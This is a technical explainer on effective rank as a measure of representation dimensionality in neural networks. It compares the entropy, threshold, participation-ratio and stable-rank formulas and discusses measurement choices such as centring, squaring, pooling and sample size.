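# Effective rank as a measure of representation dimensionality in neural networks: definition, measurement choices and sensitivity to activation functions

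## Activation matrices, singular values and the idea of effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a table of data occupies. In research on neural networks, the table usually holds the outputs of one layer, and researchers interpret the effective rank as the number of dimensions that layer uses. The outputs of a layer with 256 units could spread over 256 independent directions, but they often occupy far fewer. Effective rank doesn't have to be a whole number, so a layer can have an effective rank of 3.1.

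### From a layer to a matrix

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of simple units that operate in parallel. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write a unit as f(w·x + b). The unit multiplies each number in x, its input from the previous layer, by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function f, called the activation function, to the sum. This sum is the unit's pre-activation, and the output of f is its post-activation. The designer chooses f, and training normally adjusts only the weights and biases.

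An activation matrix records the outputs of all D units in one layer of a network for each of N inputs. It has one row per input and one column per unit. In a language model, each input is often a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Each row is the layer's representation of one input and can be pictured as a point in a space with D axes, so the whole matrix is a cloud of N points. Effective rank summarizes the shape of that cloud.

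Effective rank can be computed for any matrix, not only a matrix of activations. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) measures it for both activations and gradients (the derivatives used in training). In one of her network designs, the activations collapse onto a single direction while the gradients keep their rank, so the term "rank collapse" is ambiguous unless the matrix is specified.

### Singular values

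The vectors of length one in the plane form a circle, and multiplying each by a matrix turns the circle into an ellipse. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, works through the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−0.5, 1.5), whose ellipse has half-axes about 2.26 and 1.55 long. Those two lengths are the singular values of the matrix. The input directions that land on the two axes are perpendicular, even though matrices skew most right angles.

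In higher dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, with one singular value per axis. The singular value decomposition describes the matrix fully as A = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the perpendicular input directions, Σ the singular values and U the perpendicular output directions. Every real matrix has such a decomposition, and its singular values are unique.

The singular values of an activation matrix A measure how far its cloud of N points extends in different directions in the space of the D units. If v is a unit vector in that space, the product Av lists each point's position along v, and the length of that list (the square root of the sum of its squares) is the cloud's total extent in that direction. The first singular value, σ₁, is the largest extent in any direction. Each subsequent singular value is the largest extent in any direction perpendicular to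 the previous ones. There are as many singular values as the smaller of N and D, and a value of zero means that the cloud is flat in the corresponding direction.

This extent is measured from the origin, where every unit outputs zero, and the cloud may lie far from it. Centring removes this offset by subtracting each column's mean from that column. After centring, as Agron shows, σᵢ²/(N−1) is the variance of the data along the i-th direction. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the same values that principal component analysis produces. Without centring, the largest singular value may mostly reflect the cloud's position rather than its spread.

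Because that formula squares the singular values, a direction with ten times the singular value of another has a hundred times its variance. A calculation based on variances therefore gives weak directions far less weight than one based on singular values.

### Why exact rank fails

Linear algebra already has a notion of dimension for a matrix, the exact rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. If one unit's output is always exactly double another's, the two columns together have rank 1, and the points lie on a line.

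Almost any disturbance to a matrix of less than full rank gives it full rank. Stewart (1992), in *Determining Rank in the Presence of Error*, considers a matrix X observed only as X + E, where E is unknown error, and notes that the sum will in general have full rank whatever the rank of X. Richardson (2024), in *Approximate Matrix Rank*, makes the same point about random Gaussian noise, however faint. Rounding can have the same effect even without outside noise. According to the documentation of NumPy, a standard numerical library, a column that is an exact linear combination of other columns will generally still not produce a singular value of exactly zero, so the library's rank function ignores singular values below a small tolerance.

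Raising the tolerance to exclude real noise as well requires knowing the size of the error. Stewart argues that "small" has no meaning without this knowledge, which has to come from outside the matrix. In his example, a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.001 and an error of about 0.01. The data are compatible with a true rank of one but do not establish it. Rescaling also matters, since multiplying the second row by 1,000 makes the two singular values equal. The problem is worse for a neural network, because nobody has an error-free copy of the layer to compare with, and a weak direction may carry information that the next layer uses.

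Exact rank does not show how strongly two units are correlated unless the correlation is perfect. Suppose two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. A scatter plot of one against the other is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02, so 99% of the variance lies along one line. The exact rank is still 2, as it would be if the correlation were 0.5 or zero.

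Roy and Vetterli use the same kind of example in *The Effective Rank*, the 2007 paper that named the measure, to motivate a number that falls gradually. Their formula takes the entropy of the singular values, a measure of how evenly the total is shared among them, and raises e to that power. Applied to the covariance matrix above, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, it gives 1.06. Applied to the centred activation matrix behind that covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, it gives 1.36. Both calculations are correct, and both results are called effective rank.

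Roy and Vetterli also give the example of a matrix of four variables whose correlations depend on a single parameter ρ. Its exact rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but by their formula its effective rank falls from 4 when ρ is 0 to about 3.1 at 0.5 and about 1.5 at 0.9.

### Activation functions, dead units and saturated units

The shape of the cloud depends in part on the curve f, and most of the evidence on the subject concerns five curves. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, tanh for hyperbolic tangent, GELU for Gaussian error linear unit and SiLU for sigmoid linear unit. In the table, z is the pre-activation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last column gives the average output when z follows a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

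| Function | Formula | Range of outputs | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 upwards | 0.40 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | about −0.17 upwards | 0.28 |
| SiLU | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | about −0.28 upwards | 0.21 |

Only tanh activations have a zero mean here, because tanh is an odd function, and this holds only while the pre-activations are symmetric about zero. A large bias can break that symmetry. With the other four functions, every unit has a positive average, so the cloud of activations is centred away from the origin. The uncentred activation matrix then has one dominant singular value, a mean spike, that comes from the average activation vector.

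Sigmoid and tanh show how the mean alone can make two activation functions differ in effective rank. They are the same curve, shifted and rescaled: sigmoid(2z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z). If a sigmoid layer's pre-activations are twice those of a tanh layer, the two activation matrices are identical after centring, apart from a factor of one half. Effective rank ignores overall scale, so it is the same for both layers. Without centring, the effective ranks differ, even though the two clouds of activations have the same shape.

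ReLU's slope is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. *Tangma* (2025), a paper proposing a new activation function, explains that a unit whose pre-activation is persistently negative outputs zero and receives zero gradient, so its weights stop changing. A unit that outputs zero on every input tested is called a dead unit, and with a small test set, some units will appear dead that would be active on a larger one. A dead unit may stay dead unless changes in earlier layers push its pre-activation back above zero. Its column in the activation matrix is all zeros, so ten dead units in a layer of 256 limit the rank to at most 246. *The limitation of neural nets for approximation and optimization* (2023) notes that SiLU is much less prone to this problem. SiLU's slope does not stay at zero for negative z.

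A tanh or sigmoid unit fails differently, by saturating. Large pre-activations push it to the flat end of its range, where its output barely changes with the input. For example, tanh is 0.995 at z = 3 and 0.999 at z = 4. A saturated unit's column is almost constant, so it is large and adds to the mean spike until centring removes almost all of it.

Small gradients alone can't distinguish a tanh unit stuck at one end of its range from one that sits near −1 for half the inputs and near +1 for the rest. The slope is tiny at every input in both cases, but the second unit's column in the activation matrix varies about as much as a tanh column can. Although that unit may be hard to train, it still contributes to the spread of the activations.

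### Where the measure came from and what people use it for

Roy and Vetterli were working on signal processing, where some methods recover an unknown parameter by adjusting it until a certain matrix loses rank. Exact rank jumps between whole numbers, so an optimizer has no gradient to follow. The usual workaround was to shrink one chosen singular value, but this is sensitive to noise, requires knowing the target rank beforehand and ignores the other singular values. In their test on locating diffusion sources, both this workaround and effective rank identified the correct parameter value on clean data, but only effective rank did so with a little noise added.

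Neural network researchers now use effective rank largely as a diagnostic. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, followed 4,084 small networks through training. They computed the entropy version and a second measure at every layer, and tracked the layer with the lowest value as the likely bottleneck. About 27% of the runs ended in an effectively one-dimensional state, most of them from the first measurement on, and hardly any of the 27% learned their task. *Transforming Rank* compares layers at increasing depth in networks before training.

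Other papers use effective rank to explain or predict performance, and their interpretations differ. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that effective rank drops sharply early in training and treats this compression as part of why large networks generalize to new data. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, among networks of similar size, those with a higher effective dimension in the final layer tend to be more accurate. The two findings concern different matrices and need not conflict, but they show that neither a high nor a low effective rank is always better.

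A more basic difficulty is that different measures of rank can give very different values for the same layer. In Everett's example, a network 256 units wide, a single direction holds 70% of the total squared singular values of the activation matrix after the final block. Stable rank, which divides that total by the largest squared singular value, is therefore about 1.4, while the entropy effective rank of the same matrix is roughly 128, or half the width. The network looks nearly collapsed by stable rank but healthy by entropy effective rank.

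The choice of formula also matters outside neural networks. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice analyses 30 personality scores from 617,180 people and gets 17.47, 10.78 or 4.44 dimensions depending on the formula. The sample is too large for sampling noise to explain the spread.

Papers use the term "effective rank" for different quantities, which makes the differences easy to miss. Gowda and Mittal apply the entropy formula to unsquared singular values. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of brain recordings, applies the same formula to covariance eigenvalues, which amounts to squaring the singular values first. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio, which is a different formula.

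Sample size also distorts effective rank. Gowda and Mittal's small networks had a base width of 256, but their activations were measured on only 32 training inputs, so no layer could have had an effective rank above 32. Because of this effect of sample size, the *NeuroLens* team drew the same number of trials from each day of recording. A reader therefore cannot interpret a statement that a layer "has effective rank 40" without knowing the formula, whether the singular values were squared, whether the columns were centred, and how many inputs were used.

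## Choosing among the entropy, threshold, participation-ratio and stable-rank formulas

Every formula for effective rank uses the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the activation matrix. The formulas differ mainly in how much weight they give to the small ones. For example, a centred activation matrix with five nonzero singular values, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, has an exact rank of 5, but its effective rank ranges from 1.34 to 5 across the common measures.

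| Measure | Formula | Value for (8, 4, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of nonzero σᵢ | 5 |
| Threshold effective rank, 99% | smallest k with σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0.99 Σσᵢ | 5 |
| Threshold effective rank, 90% | smallest k with σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0.90 Σσᵢ | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank, unsquared values | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 3.67 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² | 2.18 |
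| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.69 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 1.34 |

### Entropy effective rank

Roy and Vetterli divide each singular value by the sum of the singular values to get its share, pᵢ. In the example, the sum is 16 and the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is zero when one direction accounts for the whole sum and ln k when k directions split it equally. The entropy effective rank is e^H, so k equal shares give a rank of exactly k. In the example, H = 1.30 and the entropy effective rank is 3.67.

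Roy and Vetterli prove that their effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank. It equals 1 only when a single singular value is nonzero, and it equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are the same. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant, transposing it or rotating it leaves the effective rank unchanged, so neither the overall scale of the activations nor the choice of perpendicular axes matters. Doubling one unit's output will usually change it, however, because swapping two rows or two columns is the only elementary row or column operation that preserves effective rank in general.

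If A and B are positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, like every covariance matrix), the effective rank of A + B is at most the sum of their effective ranks. Exact rank obeys this rule for all matrices of the same size, but Roy and Vetterli left open whether effective rank does. The positive semidefinite case applies to combining batches of activations. Stacking two batches, X and Y, adds the matrices XᵀX and YᵀY, which are positive semidefinite and whose singular values are the squares of those of X and Y. Without centring, the effective rank of the combined batch, computed from squared singular values, is therefore at most the sum for the two separate batches.

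The effective rank of the four-variable matrix from the previous section can be calculated by hand. The matrix is circulant, with first row (1, ρ, ρ², ρ) and each later row shifted one place from the row above. Its singular values are (1 + |ρ|)², 1 − ρ² twice, and (1 − |ρ|)², which sum to 4. Dividing them by 4 gives the probabilities of the four outcomes of tossing two independent coins, each with probability (1 + |ρ|)/2 of landing heads. The entropies of independent tosses add, so the effective rank of the matrix is the square of the value for one coin. At ρ = 0.5, each coin has probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.755, so the matrix has an effective rank of 3.08.

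### Squared or unsquared singular values

Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions, based on L. L. Campbell's 1960 result on the coefficient rate of a random process. Take a random vector with mean zero and variances σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_M along M perpendicular directions. Describing one draw exactly takes M coefficients, one per direction. Now make R independent draws and form every product that takes one component from each draw. Describing this array exactly takes M^R coefficients, but most of them have very little variance, so a good approximation can keep only the K coefficients with the largest variances. Campbell showed that the relative error can vanish as R grows while K^(1/R) approaches exp(H), the effective rank. In the example, M is 5, but K grows roughly as 3.67^R rather than 5^R.

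In this argument, the singular values stand in for variances, but for centred activations the variances are proportional to the squared singular values. Counting the significant dimensions in Campbell's sense therefore requires squaring the singular values first or, equivalently, applying the formula to the covariance matrix, which gives 2.18 in the example. The unsquared value, 3.67, still measures how evenly the singular values are spread, but Campbell's result does not justify reading it as a count of the layer's significant dimensions.

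Both calculations fit the 2007 definition, which covers any nonzero matrix. Roy and Vetterli also motivate the formula geometrically: a matrix used as a linear map stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by the factors σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Weight matrices are linear maps, so unsquared values are a natural choice for them. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) uses unsquared values to measure LoRA weight updates. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by adding a matrix of limited rank to its weights. With the limit set at 896, standard training produced updates with an entropy effective rank of 361.

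Squaring the values never raises the entropy effective rank and can lower it drastically, because it increases the shares of the large values at the expense of the small ones. In Everett's 256-unit example from the previous section, one direction holds 70% of the squared total. The entropy effective rank on squared values is then at most 9.7, which it reaches if the other 255 directions split the remaining 30% equally, so her figure of roughly 128 is possible only with unsquared values. Much of the difference between that figure and the stable rank of 1.4 comes from squaring rather than from the use of entropy.

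The choice of formula can also affect practical decisions. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used two entropy measures to choose a layer from video and multimodal models without labelled data. RankMe uses unsquared, uncentred values, while the other measure squares the values after standardizing every unit. The layers with the highest RankMe fell short of the best layer by 1.43% on average, compared with 3.99% for the squared version. Since the two measures also differ in centring and scaling, squaring alone may not explain the gap.

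### Threshold effective rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learn from rewards. They wanted to know how many directions were active in the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer. For an activation matrix Φ with d columns, they define

srank_δ(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ)/(σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ.

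They set δ to 0.01, so the leading k values must add up to 99% of the total, and they call the result the effective rank. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula and setting. Its published code adds up unsquared singular values without a centring step.

In the five-value example, the running totals are 8, 12, 14, 15 and 16. Reaching 99% of the total (15.84) takes all five values, and reaching 90% (14.4) takes four.

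The threshold effective rank depends heavily on where the last few per cent of the singular-value total lie, so a long tail of small values can dominate it. For example, a layer of 512 units might have ten strong directions with singular value 100 and 502 weak ones with singular value 1. Each weak direction has one ten-thousandth of the variance of a strong one, but together the weak directions contribute 502 to a total of 1,502. Reaching 99% of that total takes all ten strong directions and 487 weak ones, so the threshold effective rank is 497. The entropy effective rank of the same layer is 70 on unsquared singular values and 10.5 on squared ones, and its participation ratio and stable rank are both about 10.1.

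A tail that shrinks quickly does not have this effect. If each singular value is half the one before it, the first seven hold more than 99% of the total, however many follow.

A low threshold effective rank is much more informative than a high one, because faint activity in many directions is enough to keep the value high. On Atari games, Kumar and colleagues often found final values between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. A value of 20 means that the other 492 directions together hold at most 1% of the summed singular values, but a value of 497 could come from a layer that uses nearly all its directions or from one with ten strong directions and some noise.

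Some researchers apply the threshold to squared singular values. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* reports this version at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%. In the layer with ten strong directions, the squared version at 99% gives 10, while the unsquared version gives 497. In the five-value example at 90%, the squared version gives 2 and the unsquared version gives 4. For centred activations, the squared version is the number of principal components needed to explain the chosen share of the variance. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning, notes that the formula used by Kumar and colleagues has no such link to variance or to reconstructing the matrix from a few components.

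The same paper distinguishes relative from absolute thresholds. A relative threshold is a share of the total, so halving every activation doesn't change the effective rank. An absolute threshold counts the singular values above a fixed size, so the count can fall just because the layer's outputs have become smaller.

All threshold measures give whole numbers and can jump after a tiny change in the spectrum. They also fall slightly short of the full width even when all singular values are equal. For example, 512 equal singular values give 507 at the 99% threshold.

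### Participation ratio

The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. The squared singular values give the same result. In the example they are 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is 86²/4,370, or 1.69. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains how it softens exact rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. Lowering one of the n eigenvalues, but not to zero, gives a value between n − 1 and n.

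The participation ratio can be computed without a singular value decomposition, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all its squared entries. It therefore takes little computation, and it is also easier to use as a training objective. Sawada and Goyal wanted to increase the effective rank of their weight updates during training, but the slope of the entropy formula grows without limit as a singular value approaches zero. They increased the participation ratio instead, which they proved is never larger than the entropy effective rank computed from unsquared singular values.

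The participation ratio is also easier to estimate from noisy data. It needs only the sums of the second and fourth powers of the singular values, whereas the unsquared entropy formula divides by their plain sum. In *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, Thépaut and Verzelen (2021) study how accurately such sums can be estimated from one noisy copy of a p × q matrix with p ≥ q. For an even power, the sum is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and they can estimate its matching root with an error of order (pq)^(1/4). For the plain sum, the best possible error is larger by a factor of about q, apart from logarithmic terms.

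### Stable rank

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the example, this is 86/64, or 1.34. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that the stable rank lies between 1 and the exact rank and that small disturbances to the matrix change it only slightly.

The stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the sum of the squared singular values. If a single value of about 4.69 replaces the 4, 2, 1 and 1 in the example, the sum is still 86 and the stable rank is still 1.34, even though the matrix now has two directions instead of five. The entropy effective rank on squared values falls from 2.18 to 1.77.

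Ipsen and Saibaba also show that stable rank breaks some basic rules of exact rank. For example, deleting a column from a matrix can raise its stable rank but never its exact rank. Their construction translates to a layer with 101 uncorrelated units, 100 of them with equal variance and one with outputs ten times as large. This layer has a stable rank of 2, which rises to 100 if the large unit is removed. The stable rank would rise just as much if the large unit were a ReLU unit and died.

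The participation ratio and the entropy effective rank can rise in the same way. In this layer, the participation ratio rises from 4 to 100, and the entropy effective rank rises from 20 to 100 on squared values and from 89 to 100 on unsquared values. The threshold effective rank at 99% falls from 100 to 99. A rise in most of these measures therefore doesn't prove that a layer has gained a direction, because a dominant direction may only have shrunk.

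### The Rényi family

On squared values, the entropy effective rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank are members of one family. If qᵢ is the share of the squared total in direction i, the family is

R_α = (Σ qᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)),

where α is the order. The logarithm of R_α is the Rényi entropy, a generalization of Shannon's. Order 1 is the limit as α approaches 1 and gives the entropy effective rank, and order 2 gives the participation ratio. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper on training large networks, shows that the limit at infinity is the stable rank. Ecologists call these quantities Hill numbers and, as Del Giudice explains, use them to estimate the effective number of species in a community. A forest with twenty species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, has an effective number close to one. The three different dimension counts for his personality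 data are orders 1, 2 and infinity of a single spectrum.

Each member of the family is 1 divided by the typical share of a randomly chosen direction, where each direction's probability of being chosen equals its share. The order determines what "typical" means. In the example, the shares are 0.744, 0.186, 0.047, 0.012 and 0.012.

| Order | Typical share | Value | 1 divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
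| 0 | harmonic mean | 0.200 | 5 (exact rank) |
| 1 | geometric mean | 0.459 | 2.18 (entropy effective rank, squared values) |
| 2 | arithmetic mean | 0.591 | 1.69 (participation ratio) |
| Infinity | largest share | 0.744 | 1.34 (stable rank) |

For any matrix, exact rank is at least the squared-value entropy effective rank, which is at least the participation ratio, which is at least the stable rank. This order follows because a harmonic mean is never larger than a geometric mean, which is never larger than an arithmetic mean, which is never larger than the maximum. All four measures are equal only when the nonzero singular values are equal. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality, the general result behind these comparisons of means, to show that the entropy effective rank is at least the participation ratio.

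The entropy effective rank on unsquared values lies between the exact rank and the squared version. Thépaut and Verzelen define a parallel family on unsquared values, and its orders 1, 2 and infinity give 3.67, 2.98 and 2 in the example. The threshold effective rank belongs to neither family and has no fixed place in the order.

These inequalities don't let us convert one measure into another. *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on continual fine-tuning, makes this point about the entropy effective rank and the participation ratio. The measures can also order two layers differently. The layer of 101 uncorrelated units has a higher entropy rank on squared values than a layer with five equal directions and no others (20 against 5), but a lower participation ratio (4 against 5) and a lower stable rank (2 against 5). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the entropy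 formula and the participation ratio diverge when the tail is heavy, because entropy is more sensitive to it.

This kind of disagreement appears in real networks. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) measures how quickly effective rank grows with feed-forward layer width in language models trained with several optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. With the common optimizer AdamW, doubling the width multiplied the squared-value entropy effective rank by about 1.58 but the participation ratio by only 1.22. With a newer optimizer, Muon, the factors were about 1.95 and 1.77. Muon's advantage is therefore much larger by participation ratio than by entropy. Jha and Reagen conclude that with AdamW, extra width mostly adds weak directions.

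### Names that clash

The abbreviation "srank" has two common meanings. Kumar and colleagues use it for the threshold effective rank, while Gowda and Mittal use it for the stable rank, as does *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022). If a reported value is fractional, it is the stable rank, since a threshold rank is always a whole number.

The term "effective rank" is even more ambiguous. Besides the entropy and threshold formulas, it can mean the participation ratio, as in Balduzzi's *Differential Functionalism* (2026), which traces that measure back to condensed matter physics. Ipsen and Saibaba note that the term has also been used for the stable rank. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses Roy and Vetterli's notation, "erank", for an order-2 formula.

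| Name | Where | What it means there |
|---|---|---|
| srank | Kumar and colleagues | threshold effective rank, unsquared values |
| srank | Gowda and Mittal | stable rank |
| erank | Roy and Vetterli | entropy effective rank, unsquared values |
| erank, soft-rank | *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* | order-2 formula for positive semidefinite matrices |
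| effective rank | Gulcehre and colleagues | threshold effective rank, unsquared values |
| effective rank | Balduzzi | participation ratio |
| soft rank | Jha and Reagen | entropy effective rank, squared values |
| hard rank | Jha and Reagen | participation ratio |

The terms "soft" and "hard" are also ambiguous, since the order-2 formula is a soft rank in one of these papers and a hard rank in another. Software defaults add to the confusion. The effective-dimension function in the Python library driada uses order 2 by default, and it works from the correlation matrix, which gives every unit the same variance. Anyone comparing a new result with a published one should check the equation or code rather than the name.

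### Which formula suits which question

The entropy effective rank, computed from the squared singular values of the centred matrix, is the best default for estimating how many dimensions the activations occupy. It uses the whole spectrum, and Campbell's result gives it a definite meaning. Del Giudice also recommends order 1 for general use because it weights each direction in proportion to its variance.

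The participation ratio is the better choice when the data are noisy, when speed matters or when an overestimate would be harmful. *BenchScope* (2026) uses it to count the independent abilities that a set of AI benchmarks measures, because too high a count would create false confidence in the set's breadth.

Stable rank has a narrower use, which is to test whether one direction dominates. It works well for this alongside an entropy measure, but it is too insensitive to estimate dimensionality, and Del Giudice considers it too insensitive for most practical purposes. Gowda and Mittal class a run as destructively collapsed only if its stable rank ends at 1.05 or below and its entropy effective rank, computed on unsquared values, ends at 1.5 or below. Another 26% of their runs had a persistently low stable rank, averaging 1.17, but finished with an entropy effective rank above 1.5, which means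 that one direction dominated but the others had not vanished.

The threshold formula on squared values is the right one for deciding how many principal components to keep. On unsquared values, it can show that a layer's weak directions have almost disappeared, and its results can be compared with those of the reinforcement learning studies that use it. The unsquared entropy formula is also useful for comparison with earlier work and for questions in which weak directions should get extra weight.

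Running the network and computing the singular values take the most computation. Saving the full list of singular values, along with the number of inputs and whether the matrix was centred, lets other researchers calculate any of these measures later without repeating those steps.

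## Collecting the activations

The same formula can give very different effective ranks for the same network, depending on how the experimenter fills in the activation matrix. Most of the choices come before any calculation: which layer to record, which inputs to use, and what counts as a row.

### The layer and the point within it

Effective rank describes a single layer, and it can differ severalfold between layers of the same network. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained a small network to fill in missing tokens in artificial sequences. Each of its six blocks adds its output to the residual stream, a running total of 64 numbers per token. Before training, the entropy effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, was between 15.2 and 16.0 at every depth. After training on one kind of sequence, it was 14.4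 at the start of the network, 7.6 after the second block and 1.7 after the last.

Reinforcement learning studies usually record the penultimate layer. Gulcehre and colleagues chose it because everything that reaches the output passes through it. A researcher without a reason to prefer one layer should record every layer, or pick one before seeing the results. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues treat the last layer and the model's default output as separate representations, since many models normalize, average or project the last layer's activations before returning them. For example, a projection onto 512 numbers limits the rank to 512, however wide the layer is.

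Within a layer, pre-activations and post-activations can have very different ranks. Pre-activations are a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. If 64 units feed a layer of 256, the centred pre-activation matrix has a rank of at most 64, while the post-activation matrix can reach 256 because the activation function is nonlinear. Dead ReLU units lower the post-activation rank, but their pre-activations still vary, so dead units can't be detected from the pre-activation rank. Post-activations are the better default because they are what the next layer receives. In a network with a residual stream, a third option is to use the stream after each block, as Haggi-Mani and Rish did.

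### The inputs

An activation matrix can have many rows but few distinct ones. Haggi-Mani and Rish measured activations at 4,096 token positions, but their sequences use only 16 different tokens, and the network has no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer mix information between positions. Each row therefore depends only on its own token, so the matrix has at most 16 distinct rows and a rank of at most 16. The effective ranks of 15.2 to 16.0 before training were close to this maximum, even though they look low for a layer 64 units wide.

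Effective rank also depends on how often each input appears in the data. Suppose the 16 tokens had perpendicular representations of equal length. Without centring, the entropy effective rank on squared singular values would be e raised to the entropy of the token frequencies. For the same network, that is 16 if all tokens are equally common, but 7.7 if one token makes up half the data and the other 15 split the rest equally.

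Every checkpoint and every model in a comparison should see the same inputs. In reinforcement learning, an agent's experience changes as it learns, so if the activations come from its latest games, differences between checkpoints can reflect changes in the data as well as in the network. Using a fixed set of recorded observations avoids this. The observations should come from data the network did not train on, unless the question is about the training data.

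### One row per token or one row per sequence

For text and video, the experimenter can make every token a row or average the tokens of each sequence into a single row (mean pooling). Haggi-Mani and Rish compared the two on 64 sequences of 64 tokens each, which give a matrix with 4,096 rows without pooling and 64 with it.

Haggi-Mani and Rish generated their sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each token depends only on the one before. The influence of earlier tokens faded within about 5 steps in the fast chain and about 31 in the slow one. They divided the effective rank at the start of the trained network by the effective rank at the end. For the slow chain, this ratio was 6.5 with pooled rows, which indicates a severe rank collapse over depth, and 1.0 with token rows, which indicates none. For the fast chain, the two methods nearly agreed, and both showed a collapse.

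Haggi-Mani and Rish attribute the whole discrepancy to the sequences. The slow chain stays among a few tokens for a long time, so those tokens make up most of a 64-token sequence, and the 64 averages fall into a few clusters. A fast chain visits every token many times per sequence. But the clustering of the sequences is the same at every layer, so it can't fully explain why the pooled value falls with depth. A mean spike may contribute, since their definition of effective rank doesn't include centring. Averaging 64 independent tokens divides the variance around the mean by 64 but leaves the mean unchanged, so pooling makes the spike relatively larger.

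Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) added attention to the network in a follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant*, and kept every token as a row to avoid the artefact. Pooled rows are still the right choice when the next step uses the pooled vector. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on the average of each video's activations, so they computed effective rank on those averages. They left out padding (filler that brings sequences to equal length) and special tokens, which would have shifted the averages.

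Using one row per token also has a drawback, because tokens from the same sequence resemble each other. If tokens must be 31 steps apart to be nearly independent, a sequence of 64 contains only a few such tokens. Taking one random token from each of many documents gives independent rows, but each row requires a full pass through the network. Taking a few widely spaced tokens per document is a reasonable compromise.

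### How many rows

Too few rows lower the effective rank of a high-dimensional layer. Take a layer of 512 independent units whose outputs follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance. Its true participation ratio is 512. In a covariance matrix estimated from N rows, the diagonal entries are close to 1, but the other entries, which should be zero, come out as small random numbers with a mean square of about 1/N. The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the diagonal by the sum of all squared entries. For D units, the expected result is therefore about

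D² / (D + D²/N) = D / (1 + D/N).

With 512 rows, the 261,632 spurious entries add about 511 to a denominator that should be 512, which lowers the estimate to 256. The entropy effective rank on squared singular values is biased less. According to random matrix theory, its estimate for this layer is about D·exp(−D/2N) when N is at least D, and N·exp(−N/2D) when N is smaller.

| Rows | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank, squared values |
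|---|---|---|
| 128 | 102 | 113 |
| 512 | 256 | 311 |
| 1,024 | 341 | 399 |
| 5,120 | 465 | 487 |
| 51,200 | 507 | 509 |
| True value | 512 | 512 |

Chun, Canatar and colleagues derive a more general rule for the participation ratio in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. If an experiment samples N inputs and Q units from much larger populations,

1/estimate ≈ 1/N + 1/Q + 1/true value.

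The middle term matters for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. It disappears when every unit in a layer is recorded.

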